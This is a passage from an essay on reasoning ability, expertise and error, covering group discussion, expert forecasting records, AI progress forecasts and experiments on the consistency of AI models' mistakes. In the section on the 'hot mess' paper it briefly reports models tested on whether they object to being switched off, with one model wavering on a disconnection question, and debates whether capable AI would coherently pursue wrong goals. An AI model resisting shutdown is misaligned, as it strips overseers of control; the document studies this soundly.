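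An audience can hold people accountable for the result of a judgement or for how they reached it. When nobody can verify the conclusion, only the second kind of accountability is possible. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reports that laboratory research has emphasized the benefits of process accountability, but also finds blind spots in that research. One risk is that people learn to follow a procedure that looks respectable, whether or not it leads to the truth.

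### Arguing against oneself

People reasoning alone can try to imagine an audience. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students with strong views on the death penalty to read about two studies, one with evidence that it deters murder and one with evidence that it does not. Such readers usually rate the study they agree with as better designed and end up with more extreme views.

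Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help, perhaps because people who already think they are being fair can't see what they would need to change. Other students were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students rated the two studies more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

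More even ratings aren't always more accurate. Some suspicion of a surprising study can be reasonable, and the experiment had no correct ratings to compare the students' with. The technique also can't supply a fact the reader has never heard or an objection she can't think of, and people may not use it unprompted. Mercier and Sperber note that people often fail to look for evidence against their own hypothesis even when told to, but look for it without being told when the hypothesis is someone else's.

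### When discussion makes things worse

Groups whose members already agree tend to become more extreme when they talk, which psychologists call group polarization. Mercier and Sperber attribute this to members offering arguments for the shared view that nobody has a reason to challenge. Everyone leaves with more arguments for the view than they brought, all of them unchallenged. When members disagree at the start, discussion often brings them closer together.

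Agreement about goals needn't cause this if people still disagree about methods. Mercier and Sperber give the example of twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. They could easily have talked one another into demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time, but they had to work out how to proceed and settled on ending the slave trade first.

Discussion can also fail when nobody is biased. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among candidates for student president. One candidate was the best overall, and most groups chose him when every member had all the information. When the researchers divided his strengths among the members, so that each saw only a few, most groups chose somebody else.

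The members could have pooled what they knew, but conversation favors facts that several people can bring up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact known to all four will then come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, and a fact known to only one with probability 30%. In the following invented case, all four know everything good about candidate B, but each knows a different quarter of what is good about candidate A:

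| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths in total | 8 | 5 |
| Strengths each member knows | 2 | 5 |
| Strengths mentioned in discussion, on average | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Candidate A is better, but all four members start out preferring B, and their discussion seems to support that choice. Their agreement is weak evidence because they formed their preferences from largely the same information. They would do better to write down everything they know before anyone states a preference.

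### Whether abler people gain more from a check

A human check works best when the checker has formed a view independently, when someone can demonstrate the right answer, and when the challenge comes before the reasoner is committed. A philosopher can arrange the first and last of these by sending an early outline to a colleague who hasn't discussed the subject with her, but she can't make the answer demonstrable. The selection task is unusual in having a demonstrable answer. Once somebody points out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, the dispute is nearly over. Its success rates are therefore a poor guide to how discussion affects arguments about free will.

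Few of these studies measured ability separately and examined who gained most from being checked. On problems with a demonstrable answer, discussion should narrow the gap between abler and less able people. If one member of a group of five can solve the puzzle alone and convinces the other four, only those four improve. But on questions where abler people are as biased as everyone else, they have just as much to gain from an opponent. They may also be harder to correct, if they can think of a reply to each objection, or easier, if they recognize a good objection sooner. To find out, researchers would have to test people's ability, assign them at random to work with or without a critic, and compare the improvement at each level of ability.

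People may also fail to seek a check because they don't expect it to help much. Mercier and colleagues asked people to estimate how much discussion improves performance on reasoning problems. The participants greatly underestimated the improvement, as did psychologists who study reasoning.

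## Track records of human experts

Unlike the participants in most experiments, experts make the same kind of judgement for decades, and their salary or reputation often depends on it. But researchers who study experts rarely give them reasoning tests. They mostly compare experienced people with novices, or one profession with another, so their results are more directly relevant to knowledge and feedback than to reasoning ability.

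### Weather forecasters and physicians

American weather forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965. They learn within a day or so whether it rained, and then make another such forecast. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities. In one temperature experiment from the same period, forecasters gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature and a wider one with a 75% chance. The temperature fell inside the first range 54% of the time and the second 79% of the time.

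Physicians did much worse in a study first published in 1981. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009), doctors at an outpatient clinic estimated the chance that each of about 1,500 patients with a cough had pneumonia. Chest X-rays showed that only about 3% had it. Even when a doctor put the chance at 80% or 90%, no more than about a fifth of the patients had the disease.

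It is tempting to credit the difference to feedback, but the two jobs also differ in other ways. Pneumonia was much rarer in the clinic than rain is in most American cities, and rarity makes high estimates riskier. Suppose a certain sound in the lungs multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten. On a hospital ward where 30% of patients have the disease, a patient with that sound has an 81% chance of having it. In a clinic where 3% have it, the chance is 24%. A doctor who learned on the ward and then moved to the clinic would be badly overconfident, even though she reads the sound correctly. (This may not be what went wrong in the study, since the doctors appeared to use base rates correctly.)

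Doctors may also report a high probability of pneumonia to be careful, because missing a case is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, reports that most physicians acted as if they had a probability cutoff, treating patients above it as ill and patients below it as healthy. The cutoffs varied widely between physicians, so similar patients could get different care. A doctor who says 60% when the true chance is 8%, and who acts only above 60%, makes the same decisions as a well-calibrated colleague with a cutoff of 8%, but the inflated number does harm when somebody else relies on it.

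Weather forecasters also can consult computer forecasts and have years of practice at stating probabilities. The physicians had to give numbers that their work doesn't normally require.

A comparison within one profession removes some of these differences. *Receiver operating characteristic analysis* describes 56 paediatricians at different stages of training who estimated the probability of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. The positive rates were similar, at 28.6% for the X-rays and 32.9% for the cultures. Doctors with more training were better calibrated and better at telling ill patients from healthy ones on the X-rays, but showed no regular improvement on the throat cultures. Doctors normally learn the results of both tests, so feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough. This may be because a sore throat looks much the same whatever causes it, which leaves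 the doctor little to learn from.

### More information and more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment on how clinicians judge personality. He gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students the case history of a young man named Joseph Kidd in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, each with five possible answers, and said how confident they were.

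| | First instalment | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 33% | 39% | 46% | 53% |
| Share of answers right | 26% | 23% | 28% | 28% |

Guessing would have got 20% of the answers right. The participants' confidence rose by 20 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. The clinical psychologists were no more accurate than the students. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that more than 90% of the participants were overconfident by the end.

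According to the same textbook, overconfidence is generally greatest when accurate judgements are difficult, and Oskamp's questions were very difficult. That could explain why the participants ended up overconfident, but not why their overconfidence kept growing, because the questions stayed the same. A more likely reason is that each instalment made it easier to form a coherent picture of Kidd, and the participants took coherence as a sign of accuracy. The experiment covered only one patient, though, and information that answered the questions would surely have improved accuracy.

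### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl had already reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts, including clinicians like Oskamp's, with simple formulas. Both predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would get good grades. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

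William Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, the two were about equal. How much experience the experts had made no clear difference. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview with the person, which fits Oskamp's result.

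Formulas are more consistent than human experts. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and built a formula to imitate each clinician. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such a formula keeps the clinician's lasting mistakes (bias) but removes much of the variance by leaving out the effects of tiredness, mood and distraction.

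Experts do better than a formula when they know something decisive that it leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. A formula would predict that he will go this week, but somebody who knows he has just broken his leg would not. Meehl warned that experts override the formula too often, for reasons that turn out not to matter.

Average accuracy can also understate an expert's value. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have a dangerous disease. A formula that classifies everyone as healthy is right 95% of the time. A doctor who finds 40 of the 50 but also raises 100 false alarms is right only 89% of the time, yet most patients would prefer the doctor. Concluding that a formula should replace an expert therefore requires knowing which mistakes each made.

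Researchers build these formulas from past cases with known outcomes, so the method can't help with philosophy. (Goldberg's needed only the clinicians' judgements, but he needed the patients' real diagnoses to show that the formulas were better.)

### What experience can teach

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, valid cues and a chance to learn them, help explain which experts deserve trust. A cue can be valid without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but some hands are stronger than others and a player can learn which. Learning the cues takes long practice with fairly quick and clear feedback.

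Both conditions apply to particular tasks rather than to whole professions. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who cared for premature babies and could often recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses had seen many such babies and soon found out which ones were ill. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts this with how psychotherapists learn. A therapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, and can become skilled at predicting such reactions. She rarely learns which treatment would have helped most in the long run, but she may feel just as sure of her judgement about that.

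In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compiled a list of professions that broadly fits these conditions. He credited livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters with real expertise, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts with much less. The first group mostly deals with things that behave regularly, while the second predicts what people will do. The list can't show how much of the difference comes from feedback, because predicting people is probably harder anyway. Faster feedback would do little to help a stockbroker if nothing she can see predicts prices.

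If Kahneman and Klein are right, a more capable person might pick up valid cues sooner but might find only meaningless patterns where the cues are worthless.

### Tetlock's political experts

Political forecasting meets both conditions poorly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years measuring its accuracy and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), they averaged more than 12 years of experience and produced 82,361 probability estimates. PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019) puts the total at roughly 28,000 predictions. The two counts are compatible because a typical question had three outcomes, each needing its own probability (82,361 ÷ 3 is about 27,450).

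Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives examples of the questions Tetlock asked experts. One was whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or become stronger at the next election. Another was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that Tetlock asked them about countries and subjects both within and outside their specialties.

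The experts were overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. The journalist Jonah Lehrer writes that they picked the right one of three outcomes less than 33% of the time, so random guessing would have beaten most of them.

Overconfidence can make a knowledgeable expert score worse than the chimpanzee that made Tetlock's book famous. The chimpanzee stands for a forecaster who gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, which is perfectly calibrated if the outcomes happen equally often. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the others, and her favourite happens half the time. She knows much more than the chimpanzee, whose guesses are right a third of the time. But on the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the three outcomes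 so that lower is better, she averages 0.76 and the chimpanzee 0.67. If she had given her favourite 50% and the others 25% each, she would have scored 0.63 and beaten the chimpanzee.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins objects to the common summary that experts are terrible forecasters, on the grounds that other people forecast worse. Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts. But specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. Some knowledge of politics improved accuracy much more than a career spent on one region did. Simple statistical models did better than any group of people.

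Experts' fame and thinking style mattered more than their specialty. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that better-known experts did slightly worse, left-right ideology made no significant difference, and thinking style correlated most strongly with accuracy. Tetlock, borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and admit exceptions. Foxes were more accurate, and on one combined measure hedgehogs scored slightly below chance.

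Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts within their own specialties. Foxes gained a little from specialist knowledge, but hedgehogs seem to have used it to find more support for their big idea. This is the closest Tetlock's data come to supporting Descartes's fear about learned people, though it concerns knowledge and thinking style rather than reasoning ability, which Tetlock didn't test. In his later forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on intelligence tests tended to forecast somewhat better.

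Feedback helped these experts less than one might expect, because an outcome is a weak external check when it leaves much room for argument. When a forecast failed, Tetlock asked the experts about it. Many said that they had been nearly right, that the event would still happen, or that something unforeseeable had intervened. Such explanations are sometimes true, but the experts gave them much more often for failed forecasts than for successful ones, which may also have been close calls.

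The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out questions that were too easy, such as whether France would invade Germany. Experts would have done very well on these, he argued, so an average over difficult questions is weak evidence of how reliable they are in general. This is a fair objection to the claim that experts know nothing, but it doesn't explain their overconfidence, since they could have given lower probabilities on the difficult questions. Another objection is that a hedgehog may knowingly raise false alarms about a war to avoid missing a real one. When Tetlock adjusted the scores for such preferences, the foxes' lead shrank but did not disappear.

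The correlation between fame and worse judgement may also reflect selection. Television producers prefer confident guests with a simple story, so hedgehogs are more likely to become famous. The correlation can't show that fame makes judgement worse.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares specialists with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its 2022 tournament asked 169 participants about threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions with known outcomes. On AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to the results that later occurred:

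| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many school and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

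The same advances in language models lay behind all four results in the table, so a forecaster who misjudged those advances would get all four questions wrong. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together, as if the results were independent, gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which overstates how badly they did.

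The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so their success on AI may not mean they understood it better. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the true figure was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends.

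The tournament also tested whether accuracy on short-term questions could identify whom to trust on long-term ones. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks to humanity were all close to zero, so their records could not show who was right about extinction. Combining forecasts was more useful, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports a similar result from about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

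The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a fixed panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that nearly all of the forecasts fell far short of what leaders of AI companies were predicting. In a survey late that year, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment on that report that the score amounts to five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

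The next test was to forecast how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI model could complete with an 80% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

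Early reports like these make forecasters look more pessimistic than a complete record might. If somebody predicts 3.4 hours by December, a higher result could show by June that the forecast was too low, but nobody can be sure it was too high until December. Some forecasts have also clearly been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a coding benchmark on which forecasters expected scores near 90% by the end of 2025, but the best models got only about 80%.

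Still, the underestimates go back several years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters also underestimated AI progress in contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021, and that experts underestimated it even more. In the institute's tournament, by contrast, superforecasters were further off than experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also ranks experts ahead of superforecasters, and thinks that company leaders came closest, with predictions only slightly too optimistic. But these leaders gain from optimism, and people who always predict rapid progress will look most accurate whenever progress is rapid.

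Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, also examines his own record. He predicted that AI would score 32% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He blames the error partly on hedging between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected this. Forecasters can apparently learn from outcomes that arrive within months, although Todd is judging his own improvement.

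Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) get no such correction. The institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such dates partly reflect an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. Both medians fall within that range, but a careful forecaster might also put them there, and nobody can yet tell which explanation is right.

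### Philosophers and the order of questions

Researchers cannot score philosophers' verdicts against outcomes, but they can test whether those verdicts change for reasons that should not matter. In an experiment published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested 324 professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public. Participants judged pairs of moral puzzles. In both puzzles of one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Somebody can save them in one puzzle by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path.

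People who first read the trolley case about pushing someone tend to judge the case about switching the track more harshly. The philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier puzzles also substantially influenced these answers. Every philosopher had read the same puzzles by then, so a difference in information can't explain the effect. The philosophers may have used their reasoning ability to adjust their principles to fit verdicts that the order had already affected, which would make a mistake look consistent.

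In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to pause and consider other versions of each case or other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these questions, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

Like disagreement, an order effect implies a minimum error rate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and the order of presentation changes the verdicts of 20 philosophers in 100. Each of the 20 would be wrong in one of the two orders, so averaged over both orders, at least 10 verdicts in 100 are wrong.

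These experiments measured brief answers to puzzles that leave many people torn, whereas philosophers usually work on a problem for months and have colleagues and referees to criticise their work. They may be much better at finding a gap in an argument than at giving a stable verdict on a trolley problem. But they often use such verdicts as evidence for their theories, and arguing skilfully from an unstable verdict doesn't make it more stable. The comparison group also included highly educated people, so the experiments show what philosophical training adds but not what general ability does.

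### Voevodsky's errors

Mathematicians seem better placed than other experts to avoid errors because every step of a proof can be inspected, but inspection doesn't always prevent them. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described in a 2014 essay how far it had failed to prevent errors in his own work.

In the early 1990s Voevodsky wrote a paper that became a basis for much later research. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used its results. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the material while another leading mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker version that was enough for all its uses, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

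Voevodsky worried more about the other case, a theorem he and Mikhail Kapranov had announced at the end of the 1980s. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the theorem could not be true, but did not identify the faulty step in their proof. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered such criticism and satisfied themselves that they were right. Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was false until the autumn of 2013.

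His explanation was that mathematicians rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. On this account, a reputation for ability can weaken the outside check. Mathematicians might have been more suspicious of the lemma if its author had been unknown, but they might also not have read it.

Two errors from one career are too few to estimate an error rate. Voevodsky was working on mathematics that very few people could follow, and a less able mathematician could not have written either paper. The first error also did fairly little damage, because the theorems that people had built on the lemma survived its correction. Still, both cases show that an exceptional reasoner can feel certain of a mistaken claim for years, even in a subject where the mistake can be found in the written proof.

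Voevodsky turned to proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs, and worked on new foundations for mathematics that would make them easier to use. The author's reputation doesn't affect such a check, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the author intended. By 2014 he was using a proof assistant for his own mathematics, and he wrote that he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes in his arguments or about how to convince others they were correct.

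## Experiments on larger AI models and longer reasoning

Researchers can approximate an increase in reasoning ability by comparing small and large AI models from the same family, or by having one model write more reasoning before it answers. They can then see how mistakes change, an experiment they can't run on a human expert. They can also ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers.

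AI models now make far fewer errors on problems with checkable answers than they did a year ago. The research institute Epoch AI maintains a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the news outlet QbitAI.

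The problem sets differ because Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but this explains little of the rise in scores. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were flawed and no model could have solved them, the best model of 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones.

But a higher benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a model does unchecked work. Developers train reasoning models on problems with known answers, which builds the same skills that benchmarks test. A score also counts errors without showing whether the same errors recur.

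### Asking each question thirty times

Hägele and colleagues studied which kind of error remains as models improve. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA and general knowledge questions from MMLU. They also fixed bugs in real software for SWE-bench, which runs tests on the repaired code. Finally, the models answered other multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether they object to being switched off, and the researchers counted the answer that developers would want as correct.

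The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions before the real one and collected three answers with each set. They also asked the commercial models for the probability of every option instead of a single choice, so that the answers could show uncertainty.

On every task, error-incoherence (the share of error that varies between attempts) was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or, in the software task, took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

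A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this result trivially obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But harder questions could also produce more of the same mistake. Here are three invented sets of 100 questions with two possible answers each:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions, model wavers | Hard questions, model repeats itself |
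|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95 | 60 | 80 |
| Right half the time | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Average errors per 100 answers | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The experiments suggest that real models are closer to the middle column than to the right one. This is fairly good news for anyone who can't check a model's answers, since asking the same question several times would at least show the model's uncertainty.

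Researchers can measure bias only against a right answer, so Hägele and colleagues measured only variation on open-ended versions of the safety questions. They used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. The answers generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. This is their closest experiment to questions without an answer key. It can show how much a model's answers differ from one another, but not which of them is right.

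### Whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency

The models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, but this may be because those questions were harder. Similarly, people who spend months in hospital die more often than people who spend a day there, mostly because they were already more ill.

To deal with this, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors were considerably less consistent in the longer half. The software task gave a similar result.

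This comparison holds the question fixed, but the question could still cause the difference between short and long attempts, whichever model answers it. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a short plausible argument can support fewer of the options than a long one can. Suppose both short and long attempts are right 60% of the time. If every wrong short attempt picks option B, while the wrong long attempts are spread evenly over B, C and D, error-incoherence on the squared score is 60% for the short attempts and 73% for the long ones.

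Mistakes could also cause longer reasoning, rather than the reverse. A model that makes a mistake may run into contradictions and need more text to resolve them.

A better test is to vary how much a model reasons, using the companies' reasoning budget settings. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Requesting more reasoning therefore had roughly the opposite effect to long reasoning that arose by itself. This suggests that length is more a sign of difficulty than its cause, at least on hard science questions, although the companies don't publish how their budget settings work.

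Averaging had a much larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the averaging formula predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same. But averaging requires a task that the model can start afresh each time, so it can't correct actions the model has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

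### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, grouping the questions by difficulty, which they measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and errors fell fastest with size on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were just as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy.

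This happened because bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. As total error on the hardest questions fell, variance made up a growing share of it.

Results for two other model families were mixed. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3. RobertM points out that it fell with size in Gemma's other four question groups, and thinks the rising trends in Qwen3 look like noise. He accuses the paper of selective emphasis because its abstract stresses the settings in which larger models were less consistent. Someone on the researchers' side agreed with some of his points and promised revisions, and Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" in their summary.

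RobertM also objects that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias has error-incoherence close to 1, yet is almost always right. Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

The clearest effect of size came from an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The network had to predict one step at a time, starting each from wherever the last had taken it. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger ones were better at heading for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably. RobertM replies that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability, so it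 is little evidence of whether a capable system would consistently pursue a wrong goal. That is a reasonable objection to using the result in arguments about dangerous AI, but it matters less here because a wrong answer counts as an error whatever its cause.

These experiments all date from the summer of 2025. Newer models make far fewer errors on such tests, and the mix of bias and variance in the remaining errors may have changed.

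### The hypothesis behind the experiments

The experiments grew out of an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. He doubted the assumption, made in many arguments about dangerous AI, that a very intelligent machine would single-mindedly pursue one goal, because people are apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth and are still "a hot mess" of conflicting aims.

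He tested the idea by surveying scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. In every category, the entries one group ranked as more intelligent were those the other group ranked as less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and the coherence rankings look fragile because the six people who made them often disagreed widely. He also suggested a less interesting explanation for his result, that a crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone but look more erratic because people understand fewer of its reasons for acting. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a response on LessWrong, praises the survey but calls the arguments too weak for their conclusions.

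The survey also measured something different from the later experiments. Sohl-Dickstein asked whether an entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model repeats its errors. A man who gives the same answers every day but whose opinions contradict one another would be consistent by the later measure and incoherent by the earlier one. A reader commenting on RobertM's critique gives an example of ability increasing without coherence. Someone who learns a textbook superficially can solve more problems than before, but the new knowledge fits poorly with the rest of what he knows. That kind of incoherence seems more relevant to a philosopher or a policy adviser than variation between answers to a multiple-choice question, but it is also much harder to measure.

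Lower coherence doesn't necessarily mean worse results. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that serves a common purpose. If capability triples while that fraction falls from 80% to 50%, effectiveness still nearly doubles.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA, where the questions are hard enough to need them. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models less accurate. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned, so the researchers designed or selected tasks that might cause models to make mistakes. They tried these tasks on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In some trials they asked for a particular amount of reasoning,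 while in others they let the model decide how much to reason, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

In the simplest task, the researchers told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, its accuracy fell to roughly 85% to 90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same with the mathematics and improved with the code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy also stayed about the same when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. When they left the amount up to the model, its accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractions was about 70% for its shortest answers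 and 30% for its longest.

These declines may have different causes. Opus 4 became less accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused the decline. However, an instruction to think hard about a trivial question might also have led it to treat the question as a trick. R1 did badly only without a set reasoning length, so its answers may have been long because it was already having trouble with the question.

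Some questions resembled famous puzzles. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that among only 23 people there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday. One question said that in a room of n people there was a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one. Models often recognized the paradox and tried to solve it, a mistake they could make only because they already knew about the paradox. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, o3 did better with more distractions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

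The task most relevant to unchecked reasoning was predicting students' grades from facts such as how long they studied and slept. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Opus 4 relied mainly on study time when it did no reasoning. As it reasoned more, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades poorly, and its predictions got worse. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, but several other models showed no clear trend.

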